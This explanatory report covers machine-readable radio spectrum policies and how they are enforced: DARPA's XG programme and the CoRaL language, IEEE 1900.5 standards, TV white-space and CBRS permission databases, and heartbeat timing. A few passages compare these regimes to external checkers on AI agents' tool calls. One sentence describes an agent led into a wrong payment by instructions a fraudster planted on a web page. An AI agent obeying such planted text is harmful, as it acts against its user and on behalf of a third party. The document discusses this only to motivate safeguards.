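# Machine-readable, certifiable policies for autonomous agents: what radio regulation can teach about constraining AI agents

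## What does it mean for a radio to act only under a machine-checked policy?

A machine-checked spectrum policy is a written rule about radio transmission that software evaluates before a radio transmits. Regulators and engineers developed the idea for radios that pick their own frequency and power, because such a radio can choose a channel that someone else has a prior right to use. A larger system developed around these rules, including equipment approval, online databases that issue permissions, and penalties for operators who break the terms. Parts of this system now govern hundreds of thousands of commercial transmitters, while others are still used almost only in research and the military. Developers of AI agents, programs that act on websites and payment systems on someone's behalf, face a similar problem and can draw on about two decades of experience with radio.

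### Frequency, interference and the right to transmit

A radio sends information by varying an electromagnetic wave. The wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes in a second, measured in hertz; a megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles a second and a gigahertz (GHz) a billion. Power is the strength of the transmission, and a stronger signal generally carries further. A receiver picks one frequency out of everything that reaches its antenna, and it can fail when a second signal arrives on that frequency at the same time, which is called interference. Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a primer from a think tank with some corporate funding, points out that transmitting on a frequency does not use it up. Frequencies are scarce because several people want the same channel in the same place at once.

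All radio systems tolerate some interference. The law restricts harmful interference, which US rules define as an emission that endangers a navigation or safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another authorised service. The harm occurs at someone else's receiver, perhaps several kilometres away, where the transmitting radio usually cannot observe it. A rule for a machine therefore has to replace "harmful" with something measurable, such as a location, a power limit or the strength of a signal already on the channel.

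A band's incumbents are the users with a prior right to it. They include television stations, the weather radars that warn airports of wind shear, and naval radars along the US coast. Private users often hold this right through a licence, which lets them transmit on stated frequencies in a stated area and in many cases bars others from using those frequencies there. In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues licences, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the frequencies of federal bodies such as the navy.

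Unlicensed radio use needs no individual permission. The manufacturer of a Wi-Fi router designs it to the FCC's technical limits and obtains approval for the model, and the buyer plugs it in. In exchange, the buyer's legal position is weak. The federal rule in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *General conditions of operation*) requires that an unlicensed device cause no harmful interference and accept any interference it receives. Its operator must switch it off when an FCC official reports that it is causing harmful interference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) required manufacturers to print the first two conditions on most such devices. Such a label only instructs the owner, whereas under a machine-checked policy, software enforces the condition.

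### Why regulators let radios choose

For most of the twentieth century, regulators decided in advance who could use each frequency. The FCC's *Spectrum Policy Task Force Report* (2002) traces the system to the sinking of the *Titanic*, whose communications failures led Congress to ban transmission without a federal licence in 1912. Later regulators assigned frequencies band by band and service by service. This kept users apart, but it also reserved channels for licensees even when they had nothing to send. Zhao and Sadler, in *Dynamic Spectrum Access*, compare it to a timetable that gives every sender fixed slots although the traffic comes in bursts, so some slots are bound to go empty.

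The FCC looked for those gaps in July 2002, when its staff measured use below 1 GHz in four cities and a Washington suburb. They found cellular bands busy and many others silent for some or all of the time. The task force concluded that in many bands the rules on access were a bigger obstacle than physical scarcity. It also had data showing that a police dispatch channel in New York State was typically occupied less than 15% of the time but close to 85% at its peak. A police force needs its channel at those peaks, so it cannot give the channel up merely because it is quiet on most days. It might, however, lend the channel to someone who will reliably stop transmitting as soon as the police need it.

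Later studies measured how much of the spectrum was idle. For *Spectrum Occupancy Measurements*, McHenry, McCloskey and colleagues (2005) placed antennas on a Chicago tower for two days and counted a frequency as occupied when the received power crossed a threshold. They found 17.4% of the spectrum occupied across nearly all of the range from 30 MHz to 2.9 GHz. Similar work found 13.1% in New York City and 1% at Green Bank, a very quiet rural site in West Virginia. The team thought the Chicago figure was too high for many bands because their instrument counted the whole slice of spectrum around a narrow signal as occupied. The method can also make a channel look empty when people are receiving signals on it. The band that includes GPS scored close to zero in Chicago, where plenty of people were surely using GPS, because the satellite signals reach the ground too faint to cross such a threshold.

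A cognitive radio senses its surroundings and chooses its own frequency and power, so it might find gaps in spectrum use that come and go. Joseph Mitola, a radio engineer, coined the term in 1998, and the FCC's *Facilitating Opportunities for Flexible, Efficient, and Reliable Spectrum Use Employing Cognitive Radio* (2003) defined it broadly as any radio that adjusts its transmitter in response to its environment. Some cordless phones already qualified, since the rules for their band required them to find an unoccupied channel before connecting a call. The FCC envisaged more ambitious uses, with some radios using a licensee's frequencies under a lease and others using idle frequencies without the licensee's consent. Some commenters objected that the technology was still immature. The FCC (2005) later concluded that cognitive radios could make reliable secondary use of spectrum and still return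 it rapidly to the licensee, and it saw no need to prescribe one technical model for such leases.

### The parts of the regime

A machine-checked policy consists of rules that a machine can evaluate. *A Semantic Framework for Enabling Radio Spectrum Policy Management and Evaluation* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the US Air Force Research Laboratory to convert English-language regulations into such rules. Many of the regulations were already conditionals that permit or deny a device's request for a frequency in a given range at a given place. One rule for 1755 to 1780 MHz, for example, gives a type of military radio primary status at six named bases and test ranges. The framework can also grant permission with obligations. A commercial user of the same band must first have coordinated nationwide with other users, which a machine cannot verify from a request that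 lists only a frequency and a location.

A rule has no effect unless a component, called a policy checker, applies it before the radio transmits. The checker relies on evidence such as the radio's location or the power it senses. Some radios gather this evidence by listening, as certain 5 GHz Wi-Fi devices must do for radar. Zhao and Sadler point out that the incumbent's receivers are what need protection, but receivers are much harder to detect than transmitters. A radio can instead listen for the incumbent's transmitters over a wider circle, whose radius is the incumbent's transmission range plus the distance at which the radio's own signal would disturb a receiver. If there are no transmitters in that circle, the radio's signal won't disturb any of the incumbent's receivers. However, the radio will also pass up channels it could safely have used. Because detection sometimes fails, Zhao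 and Sadler argue that a limit on interference should specify both the highest interfering power an incumbent must tolerate and the highest probability with which a newcomer may exceed that power. The probability must be above zero, because otherwise the newcomer could never transmit.

A permission database moves the check out of the radio and into a certified online service, which the radio must consult to learn which channels and power it may use at its location. The best-known US example is the spectrum access system (SAS) for the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), the shared band from 3.55 to 3.7 GHz. Before CBRS existed, NTIA's Commerce Spectrum Management Advisory Committee (CSMAC) described a strict version of the idea. Its *Interference and Dynamic Spectrum Access Subcommittee Interim Report* (2010) recommended that a device transmit only while it holds a continuously renewed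 authorisation, that it stop if the authorisation fails to arrive, even if the cause is a broken connection, and that a remote command be able to switch it off.

Certification is formal approval after tests against published requirements, and it applies to databases as well as devices. The other parts depend heavily on it, because a policy checker protects nobody if the radio can act against its decisions. Since 2001 the FCC has required radios certified as software-defined, meaning that software sets their operating parameters, to include some defence against unauthorised modification. But approving a model doesn't control what happens to each unit after it is sold. Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National...*, traced interference with government radars partly to certified devices that operators had altered.

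Penalties on people and companies deal with interference that the technical parts fail to prevent. The CSMAC subcommittee wanted more money for field monitoring and a tiered scale of penalties, with the heaviest for interference that endangers safety-of-life systems. It argued that wider spectrum sharing would require agencies that had focused on preventing interference to work on enforcement too.

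### One decision to transmit

For example, a warehouse owner near a naval port might buy a certified base station to run a private wireless network in the CBRS band. Before offering any service, the station sends the database its location and the channel and power it proposes to use. The database applies a ranking that Westling describes: federal incumbents, mainly naval radars, come first, then holders of priority licences for the area, then everybody else, including the warehouse. The database's software checks whether any higher-ranked user needs the channel there. If none does, it returns a grant, which is a time-limited permission to transmit on that frequency at up to a given power. If a navy radar needs the channel, the database refuses the request or offers another channel. If a ship arrives later, the database withdraws the grant and the station has to stop transmitting.

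Nobody relied on the station's own estimate of what the navy could tolerate. The manufacturer can make the station's software as crude or as sophisticated as it likes, because the software's choices take effect only after a separate program has checked them against the rule. The arrangement does depend on a correct location and a station that stops when told to, and the database cannot ensure either by itself.

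### What reached the market

Databases, built-in checks, certification and penalties are all in commercial use. Boulware and Romaniello (2024), in *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, counted 400,403 active CBRS devices on 1 July 2024, about three times the number in April 2021. The OnGo Alliance's *Policy Positions and Priorities on the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2026), an industry document defending the band, lists 440,416 base stations on 1 May 2026. If the two counts are comparable, growth has slowed considerably.

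Numbers like these show that the system operates, but whether it was the best use of the band is disputed. Westling quotes a 2023 paper by Randall Berry, Thomas Hazlett and two co-authors, who saw no evidence that CBRS had reduced delays or moved large amounts of spectrum to more valuable uses, and noted that rival countries had brought substantially more spectrum into use through exclusive licences. The supply of databases is also not guaranteed. Neenan (2026), in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*, reported that Google will stop running its CBRS database in June 2027, so its customers will need another.

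General-purpose policy languages, by contrast, came out of military research, including a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a language called CoRaL. They have mostly stayed close to military research. The framework that Santos and colleagues built was used in live field exercises as part of a prototype. A working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional and standards body, completed a standard language in 2020 and later found it too limiting. The language suited a checker that approves or rejects a proposed transmission, but the group wanted a checker that could also return the set of transmissions the rules would allow. A revision is under way.

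Most commercial radios in shared bands do not use such a language. Engineers have instead written the rules into the device's firmware (its built-in software) or into the program that runs the database. The commercial record therefore provides good evidence about databases and certified equipment, but little about radios that reason over a written policy.

### From radios to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, for instance to send an email to a given address or pay a given merchant forty dollars. Like the base station's request, a tool call exists as data before it has any effect, so a separate program can inspect it and refuse it.

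Many of these calls reach shared infrastructure, meaning systems that many people depend on and that the agent's owner does not control. Examples include websites, payment networks, cloud services that rent out computing and storage, and, for agents that dispatch or steer vehicles, roads. The counterpart of radio interference is the damage one user's agent does to other users of these systems. A flood of automated requests can slow a shop's website for human customers, and a mistaken command to a cloud service can delete files that another team needs.

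Some parts of the radio regime might work for constraining AI agents and others might not. A few quantities, chiefly frequency, power, place and time, describe most of what a regulator wants to know about a transmission. A payment request is harder to judge, because it can be correct in every field and still be wrong if the instruction behind it came from text that a fraudster planted on a web page. Authority also differs, because two agencies together control the right to transmit in the United States, while no comparable pair decides what software may do on the web, in a bank's systems and on the road.

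## How is a spectrum rule written so that a radio can check it?

The most ambitious early attempt to write spectrum rules for machines was neXt Generation (XG), a military programme that DARPA began in the early 2000s. Marshall (2002), in *Spectrum Management Protocols in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Next Generation*, explains that US forces abroad had to clear each radio system, frequency by frequency, with each country where they meant to use it, which took too long for modern operations. DARPA wanted radios that would find idle frequencies on arrival and still follow the host country's rules.

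### Taking the rules out of the radio

DARPA at first planned to build the controls into the design of a particular radio. According to Marshall, it dropped that plan because regulators would still have had to approve one radio at a time. Regulators had also not yet decided what a frequency-choosing radio should be allowed to do, so there were no settled rules to build in. The programme therefore decided that engineers would define a general set of behaviours for the radio, and a separate policy would hold the thresholds and limits. A regulator could begin with a cautious policy and relax it with experience, without anyone redesigning the radio.

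Marshall borrowed a second idea from computer security, where designers put the critical functions into a small trusted core so that evaluators can concentrate on it. In XG, the core would contain whatever keeps interference below the set threshold. Software that only finds better frequencies would be outside the core, so manufacturers could keep improving it without going back to the regulator.

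BBN Technologies, a research contractor, wrote XG's first policy language. It based the language on OWL, which web researchers had designed to describe concepts and the relations between them. Ramanathan and Partridge (2005) report in *Next Generation (XG) Architecture and Protocol Development (XAP)* on work between June 2003 and December 2004 that produced a language framework and a program for checking proposed transmissions against it. They imagined changing a radio's rules by inserting a different memory card or downloading a new file.

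SRI International, a research institute, replaced it in the programme's next phase with the Cognitive Radio Language (CoRaL), which kept some of BBN's concepts but was otherwise a new design. Spectrum rules are full of numbers, such as frequency ranges, power limits and hours of the day. Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2007) argued in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* that some existing policy languages could not do the numerical reasoning XG needed, and that others were so expressive that they would run too slowly.

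### What a CoRaL policy contains

A CoRaL policy consists of one or more rules that begin with "allow if" or "disallow if", followed by a condition. The simplest example that Wilkins and colleagues give is a permission to transmit between 5180 and 5250 MHz:

`allow if centerFrequency(req_transmission) in {5180.0 .. 5250.0}`

Here `req_transmission` is the transmission the radio proposes, and `centerFrequency` returns the middle of the proposed channel. Disallow rules work the same way, but they forbid transmissions instead of permitting them. One forbids transmission in the aircraft navigation bands, including 2700 to 2900 MHz, in every situation the team modelled, even a natural disaster. If no rule permits a transmission, the radio may not make it.

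The conditions are formulas in a typed, restricted version of first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Its formulas can join conditions with "and" and "or", and can state that some object of a given kind exists or that a condition holds for all objects of that kind. "Typed" means that every object has a declared kind, such as Frequency or Power, and every function accepts only certain kinds.

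The restriction applies mainly to the quantifiers, "exists" and "for all". In full first-order logic, no program can answer every question. CoRaL therefore confines quantifiers to finite sets and a few other manageable cases. If a radio submits three sensor readings, the checker needs at most three comparisons to determine whether one of them is below a threshold.

Policies and radios also need a shared vocabulary, which the SRI team calls an ontology. An ontology declares the kinds of object and the functions that apply to them, but it cannot itself allow or disallow anything. SRI supplied vocabularies for subjects such as frequencies, signals, time and antennas, and a policy author can add more. *Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing* (Denker, Elenius and colleagues, 2007) did this for twelve channels provisionally set aside for a conference in Dublin. The organisers' conditions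 referred to "Dublin city" and Trinity College. The policy defined the city as a circle of 15 km around a point in the centre, and the college as a circle of 400 metres.

Some limits are curves, because a transmitter always leaks power into the frequencies beside its channel. A power mask limits the leakage at each distance from the channel's centre. CoRaL stores the mask as a list of points and joins them with straight lines or steps. In the mask for one 5 GHz rule, the signal may be at full power up to 9 MHz from the centre, but it must be at least 20 decibels weaker (a hundredth of full power) at 11 MHz and 40 decibels weaker (a ten-thousandth) at 30 MHz. Halfway along the line from 9 to 11 MHz, the limit is 10 decibels below full power, or a tenth. The radio's request includes its own mask, and a built-in function tests whether that mask stays under the permitted one.

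A checker applies the formula exactly as the author wrote it, even where the formula departs from what the regulator meant. The published examples, which their designers offered as illustrations, contain such gaps. The 5180 to 5250 MHz rule tests only the centre of the channel, so a signal 20 MHz wide and centred on 5250 MHz would satisfy it while reaching 5260 MHz. The Dublin organisers required antennas that radiate equally in all horizontal directions, but the printed policy tests only the antenna's height and polarisation. Denker and colleagues describe a rule that opens some bands during a special event if the radio is inside a certain region, but the printed code joins those two conditions with "or", which makes the permission much wider. In 2007, SRI's tools for writing and analysing policies were still future work.

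### One request and its possible answers

Before each transmission, the radio's control software sends the checker a request that can include facts about the radio, facts about the proposed transmission, and evidence such as a location or a sensor reading. The checker compares the request with all the policies in force. It first sets aside policies that cannot apply. If the request is for 400 MHz, it can drop a rule about 2700 to 2900 MHz. It then substitutes the request's values into the remaining policies' conditions and simplifies the result.

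One of the SRI team's examples is a "listen before talk" rule, which lets a radio use a channel only if it has first listened and detected almost no signal. In English, the rule allows a transmission if the strongest signal the radio has sensed is at most −80 dBm and the radio's effective radiated power is at most 10 milliwatts. The unit dBm measures power in decibels relative to one milliwatt, so −80 dBm is a hundred-millionth of a milliwatt. Effective radiated power accounts for how strongly the antenna concentrates the signal.

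Suppose that this is the only rule that could permit the transmission. The outcome then depends on what the radio puts in its request:

| Strongest signal sensed | Proposed power | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| −92 dBm | 8 mW | Yes |
| −75 dBm | 8 mW | No |
| −92 dBm | not stated | Yes, if the power is at most 10 mW |
| no reading supplied | 8 mW | Yes, if a reading shows at most −80 dBm |

In the first case, both conditions hold. In the second, another signal on the channel is too strong, and lowering the radio's power would not help. In the last two, one condition holds and the other is still open, so the checker returns the open condition. A sophisticated radio can fill in the missing power value, or listen to the channel and send the request again with a reading. A simple radio can ignore the condition and try the next frequency in a table, so it will miss some opportunities but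 won't transmit without approval.

The conditional answer matters because listening takes time and energy, and a radio may not have advance information about which facts a newly loaded policy requires. It was also the hardest part to build. Wilkins and colleagues say that their first checker returned only yes or no, and that one that could return conditions was still in development.

### A checker without memory

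SRI's checker is stateless. It keeps no record of earlier requests and decides each one using only the request and the loaded policies. The team chose this design to make the checker easier for officials to approve. A checker with a memory could be in an unlimited number of states, and its decisions would depend on the quality of its stored information and when it last received an update. Wilkins and colleagues thought such a program might be nearly impossible for a government authority to verify.

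But some rules depend on the past. Denker and colleagues mention a policy that lets a radio transmit if it has detected nothing above a threshold for a certain number of seconds. A stateless checker cannot count those seconds, so the radio has to keep the history and submit a summary as evidence. Much of the complexity that the designers removed from the checker reappears in the radio's own software, where somebody still has to verify it.

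The checker also depends on the radio for every other fact. It has no sensor or timestamped log of its own, so it cannot tell a real reading of −92 dBm from an invented one. Even a radio that reports accurately can satisfy a loosely written rule without meeting its purpose. The printed listen-before-talk rule requires only that at least one reading be low enough, not that the reading be recent or come from the channel the radio is about to use. A radio with one low reading and one high one would pass. The example is deliberately simple, and an author could write a tighter rule using CoRaL's vocabularies for signals and time, but would first have to recognize that these conditions are needed.

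Allow and disallow rules also leave out duties, such as a device's duty to look for radar while it uses a channel. Ginsberg, Horne and Poston, in *Cognitive Radio, Spectrum Policy Specification, and the Semantic Web*, write this duty in two ways. The first is a plain logical statement that a check is required if a channel is in use and the last radar check was at least nine seconds ago. This statement helps in working out whether two policies conflict, but it does not make the device do anything. For that, the device needs a rule triggered by an event, such as "when the timer rings, check for radar, and if there is any, tell the other devices to leave". They recommend using both, with the logical statement to define the duty and the event rule to carry it out. CoRaL's checker, in contrast, only responds to requests, so if conditions change during a transmission, the radio's control software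 has to detect the change and submit a new request.

### Certifying the parts separately

The main benefit the SRI team promised regulators was less certification work. A laboratory would certify the checker and each policy once, then confirm that each radio model correctly interprets the checker's answers. After that, the radio could load any approved policy without further approval. With ten radio models and fifty policies, an authority that could approve the parts separately would have 61 items to approve (ten radios, fifty policies and one checker) instead of 500 combinations to test.

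The separation would also let radios and policies develop at different speeds. A radio that cannot supply what a new policy requires gets no permission under that policy, so it loses a chance to transmit but causes no interference. Wilkins and colleagues saw this as a way out of a deadlock in which regulators were waiting to see the technology and engineers were waiting to see the rules.

A radio built from approved parts may still break the rules. Policies that are harmless individually may interact when a radio loads several, and even a perfect policy checker is of little use if the radio's sensor misses other signals. *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, a plan by Boksiner, Chang and colleagues from US Army and Navy laboratories, describes how to test the complete radio. Engineers connect at least four radios through cables and attenuators, which weaken the signals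 as distance would. They load a policy, simulate the surrounding radio traffic, and then inject an interfering signal or a false change of position while a recorder captures everything the radios emit. The plan includes separate tests of whether the radios obey limits on frequency, power, place and time, and another test with several policies loaded at once. Boksiner and colleagues also insist that someone other than the manufacturer measure how quickly the radios abandon a channel, even if the manufacturer guarantees that time by design.

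Loading new policies in the field also creates a security problem, because a forged policy could let a radio that accepts it transmit in any band. Engineers had recognised this by 2006. The proceedings of a symposium held that year, published by NTIA, include one paper on authenticating the policies that radios load and another on assessing whether policy-based radios conform to their rules.

### How fast the checker ran

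Speed was a safety requirement in XG, because a radio that waits too long for an answer may still be on the channel when its rightful user returns. According to Wilkins and colleagues, XG radios had to be able to leave a channel within 50 milliseconds, so the checker had to answer faster than that. If no answer came in time, the radio had to treat that as a refusal.

The team loaded more than 50 policies into the checker, most of them more complicated than the listen-before-talk example. They then used real sensor data to generate a request for every megahertz up to 2500 MHz, or about 2,500 requests per sensor sweep. On an ordinary laptop, the checker handled about 200 requests a second.

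The average of 5 milliseconds is well under the limit of 50, and no real radio would ask about every channel at once. But the limit protects other users, so it has to hold for even the slowest request, and an average doesn't show how long that took. The figure also comes from a checker that only answered yes or no. Working out conditions for transmitting is harder, and a radio that receives one may need to listen again and send a second request before it can transmit.

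### The field test at Fort A.P. Hill

DARPA and Shared Spectrum Company, the contractor that built the XG radios, tested them on an army range in Virginia from 15 to 17 August 2006. They mounted six radios in vans and drove them past military and civilian radios that did not use XG. More than a hundred people from government and industry watched, and in part of the test they told the drivers where to go.

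The test had three main criteria, as McHenry, Livsics and colleagues (2007), in *XG dynamic spectrum access field test results*, explain, and the first was to cause no harm to existing users. DARPA gave each a numerical target:

| Criterion | Main targets |
|---|---|
| Cause no harm | Leave a frequency within 500 milliseconds; keep the loss of signal quality at a protected receiver to 3 decibels |
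| Work as a network | Connect two radios within 5 seconds and six within 30; restore a six-radio network within 500 milliseconds of a frequency change |
| Add value | Need no frequencies assigned in advance; fill at least 60% of the available spectrum with a six-radio network |

The time limit for leaving a channel was thus ten times looser than the 50 milliseconds for which SRI designed its checker.

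The testers first switched off the XG radios' adaptation and drove the route on fixed frequencies. As the vans passed, the error rates of the existing radios rose, which confirmed that the set-up could detect interference. When the testers repeated the drive with adaptation on, the error rates usually rose slightly or not at all, and the XG radios stayed connected as they changed frequency. When two XG networks on the same frequency approached each other, they automatically moved to separate frequencies. A few times the networks did not behave as predicted, and the developers drew up a list of corrections.

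Some conditions made the test harder than normal use. In each pair of existing radios, one only transmitted and the other only received, so an XG van could drive up to a silent receiver without detecting any signal. The developers believed this artificially increased the number of errors. But television sets and many other devices that spectrum rules protect are also silent receivers, so similar errors may occur in normal use. Other choices made the test easier. The XG radios transmitted at a tenth of a watt, although their designers had planned for a 30-watt amplifier, and could use only six frequencies, which the testers had entered beforehand. Shared Spectrum also had a stake in the result, since it had to meet DARPA's targets to continue to the next phase.

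CoRaL also did not control a radio in the test. Denker and colleagues explain that the vans carried a simpler checker from Shared Spectrum, which used a less expressive language. SRI's checker ran separately on recorded sensor data, using policies of equivalent function. The Fort A.P. Hill test is therefore good evidence that radios can detect others and move out of the way quickly under a short list of machine-readable limits, but it provides much less evidence about a rich policy language.

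Shared Spectrum later tested more of the process. *Experimental Field Test Results on Feasibility of Declarative Spectrum Management* (Perich, Foster and colleagues, 2008) describes field experiments with a system that distributed policies to radios and restricted their access to spectrum by frequency, time and place.

### From CoRaL to the IEEE standards

A language that only one contractor's radios can read cannot serve as a common rulebook, so the work moved to the IEEE. Its 1900.5 family has three main parts. The first, IEEE 1900.5 (2011), sets out the requirements for a policy language and the architecture of a radio system that uses one. Kokar (2012) used its terminology in a webinar for the radio industry on policy languages and automatic reasoning. IEEE 1900.5.1 (2020) defines a language, which the working group is now revising so that a checker can return more than a yes or no. SRI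 had wanted something similar in 2007, with its conditional answers, so the revision is an attempt to standardise a capability that researchers have worked on for almost twenty years.

The third part, IEEE 1900.5.2 (2017), instead defines spectrum consumption models, which are machine-readable descriptions of how a particular transmitter or receiver uses spectrum. A transmitter's model includes its power, power mask, location and hours of operation, and how its signal fades with distance. A receiver's model includes the strongest interference it can tolerate at each frequency. A program can use these models to calculate whether the transmitter and receiver are compatible.

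For example, suppose a transmitter has a power of 30 dBm and a receiver tolerates interference of up to −95 dBm on the same frequency. If the signal loses 110 decibels on the way, it arrives at −80 dBm, which is 15 decibels too strong, and the program reports a conflict. If the transmitter moves and the signal now loses 130 decibels, it arrives at −100 dBm and the transmitter and receiver can coexist.

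Whoever writes a CoRaL policy must decide in advance which conditions make a transmission safe. With consumption models, users describe what they need, and the program works out the conditions for each case. This also helps with silent receivers, because a receiver with a model no longer has to be detected by radio. But someone must describe every receiver accurately, and an owner who overstates a receiver's sensitivity can keep newcomers off spectrum they could safely have used.

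Interest in machine-readable spectrum rules has remained strongest in defence. McDonald, Swain and Fritz report in *A Standardized Approach to Digital Spectrum Policy Management for Dynamic Spectrum Access* that the US Defense Spectrum Organization was converging on policies as the fundamental basis for radios' decisions to transmit. The Air Force work on translating regulations into rules, which Santos and colleagues described in 2020, is another example.

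### Why commercial bands went another way

No regulator appears to have required a general policy language of this kind in a commercial band. The FCC has instead set requirements for results. Ginsberg and colleagues note that under the 5 GHz radar rule, a device must detect test signals at least 80% of the time and its network must leave the channel within ten seconds. The manufacturer decides how to program the device to do this. In the CBRS band, the rules are mainly in the databases.

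Timing partly explains this. The IEEE language was not finished until 2020, when CBRS was already in service, so a regulator that wanted to open a band in the years after XG had no finished standard to cite.

Commercial radios probably also have less need for a general language. Such a language is most useful to an organization like an army, whose radios cross borders, change missions and work in dozens of bands. A commercial device, such as office Wi-Fi equipment, usually works in a few bands under rules that seldom change, so its manufacturer can write them into the firmware. Ginsberg and colleagues pointed out that this is wasteful, because ten manufacturers that each implement two versions of a rule must write and maintain twenty programs, whereas with a shared format each would need only one translator. That saving grows with the number of rules, and for a handful it may not justify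 the effort of agreeing on a format. If rules change from hour to hour, as when a navy ship approaches a port, a database can apply the change centrally, and the radio only needs to process a grant.

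## How does a radio get permission from a database, and who vouches for the database?

The United States uses permission databases in three parts of the spectrum: unused television channels, the CBRS band at 3.5 GHz, and parts of the Wi-Fi band at 6 GHz. Radios get permission in a similar way in all three, and private operators run the databases with the FCC's approval. The three differ mainly in how long the permission lasts, which depends largely on how quickly the incumbents' needs can change.

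### Television white spaces

A television white space is a channel that no station uses in a particular area. The FCC's licence records contain the stations' locations, power and channels, so a program can calculate where viewers need protection without anybody listening for signals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *White space database*, as it stood in July 2026, a radio sends the database its location, serial number and FCC identifier, which shows that the FCC has approved the model. A fixed radio, such as one on a farm building, must also register its antenna height and the name of a person responsible for it. The database checks the identifier against the FCC's list of certified equipment and returns a list of available channels. The radio may transmit only after it receives this list, and only on the channels in it.

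Some incumbents do not appear in the licence records, such as theatres that use wireless microphones on empty television channels and hospitals that monitor patients on channel 37. They must enter their own locations in the database. Microphone users must also enter the days and hours of use, and they get no protection on other dates. The database therefore sends each radio the current list along with the changes scheduled for the next 48 hours. If a theatre has booked a channel for Saturday evening, a radio that checks in on Friday evening is already instructed to leave the channel by then.

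The FCC originally required these radios to recheck their list at least once a day, and a radio that lost contact could keep transmitting until the end of the following day. Letting permission last that long carries little risk when the incumbent is a television mast, because the mast doesn't move.

### The three tiers of CBRS

Naval radars move, so the CBRS band needs a faster system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) sets out the band's three tiers of users. The incumbents in the top tier include the military radars and some satellite earth stations, which are dishes that receive very faint signals from space.

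Holders of priority licences come next. Each licence lets its holder use a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. A county can have at most seven of these licences, and one company can hold at most four of them. The FCC auctioned the licences in 2020. The auction raised $4.6 billion from 228 bidders, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026), a summary of a panel discussion.

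A priority licence is weaker than an ordinary exclusive licence. The holder can request a particular channel, but the database chooses it and may change it temporarily to protect an incumbent. The licence also keeps others off the channel only where the holder uses it. The database draws a boundary around each of the holder's base stations, at the distance where the signal should have faded to −96 dBm, and lets other people use the channel outside it. If a base station doesn't contact the database for seven days, it loses its protected area until it reconnects.

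All other users belong to the third tier, general authorised access, which requires no individual licence. They may transmit wherever the higher tiers leave room, but they have no protection from one another. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of CBRS radios used this free tier in July 2026, based on an analysis of one database operator's records. Many of those radios may also be using a priority channel. In the government's count for July 2024, Boulware and Romaniello found that 94.9% of base stations had a grant in the free tier, but only 71.4% depended on it entirely.

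### Registration, grant and heartbeat

A CBRS base station exchanges three kinds of message with its database: registration, grant and heartbeat. The industry's standards body, the Wireless Innovation Forum, published a common format for them in *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016).

At registration, the station sends its FCC identifier, serial number, owner's contact details, antenna height, requested tier and location, which must be accurate to 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. Category A stations may radiate up to 1 watt in a 10 MHz channel, and Category B stations up to 50 watts. Only a professional may install a Category B station, and its registration must include the antenna's direction, tilt and beam width, because a 50-watt antenna pointed out to sea can interfere with a ship's radar much more than one pointed inland.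 The database can check the identifier against the FCC's list of certified equipment, but it cannot verify most of the other details.

The station then requests a grant for a frequency range and a maximum power. Even if the database approves the request, the station is not yet allowed to transmit.

A station gets permission to transmit by sending the database a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals for each of the station's grants. According to Google Cloud's instructions for customers, the database's reply contains an expiry time, and the station may transmit until then. To continue without a break, it must send another heartbeat before that time. A station that loses its internet connection can't get a new expiry time, so it must stop when the old one passes. CSMAC had recommended this arrangement in 2010, before the band opened.

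The length of each permission depends on where the station is. Google Cloud's *SAS*, an announcement to customers, lists a four-minute permission for a station that is inside a coastal or other protection area and uses the lower 100 MHz of the band, and suggests a heartbeat every 60 seconds. Outside these areas, the permission lasts six hours and the suggested interval is 30 minutes. Google had used four minutes there too until the FCC approved the longer time. The longer permission lets a station far from any radar keep working through a short internet failure.

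By law, the database must clear a channel within 300 seconds of learning that a federal radar is using it. If a station renews its four-minute permission just before the radar appears and then loses its connection, the permission expires after 240 seconds. Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters*, a page from an equipment manual, describes a 60-second margin between the expiry time and when the station must be silent. The total is 300 seconds, so the channel should be clear on time even if the database cannot reach the station.

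Phones and other devices that connect through a base station do not contact the database. They may transmit only if they can receive and decode an authorisation signal from the base station. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a time limit for each link in this chain:

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A sensor reports a federal radar, or the database learns of one in another way | The database must confirm within 300 seconds that affected stations have stopped or moved to another frequency |
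| The database instructs a base station to stop, change frequency or reduce power | 60 seconds |
| A base station passes such an instruction to a phone or other connected device | 10 seconds |
| A station's registered details change | The station must update the database within 60 seconds |

### When a naval radar appears

The databases get information about ships mainly from sensors along the coast. Private companies run the sensors, and the FCC must approve each sensor network separately from the databases that use it. When a sensor detects a radar, it activates the surrounding protection area, and the database must move or suspend any station there whose signal could contribute too much interference. The rules kept CBRS stations out of large coastal zones until the FCC had approved a sensor network and a database had begun to use it.

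The rules were written to avoid having the navy tell the databases where its ships are, although that would be simpler. They bar databases from connecting to military systems, with narrow exceptions, and from keeping information that reveals a federal radar's movements. A sensor only has to report that a signal is present in an area.

The 300-second limit is 600 times longer than the half second DARPA gave its XG radios to leave a frequency. A slow response can still protect a ship's radar if the sensors detect it before the ship comes close enough for the base stations to cause serious interference. The protection therefore depends on sensitive, well-placed sensors that keep working.

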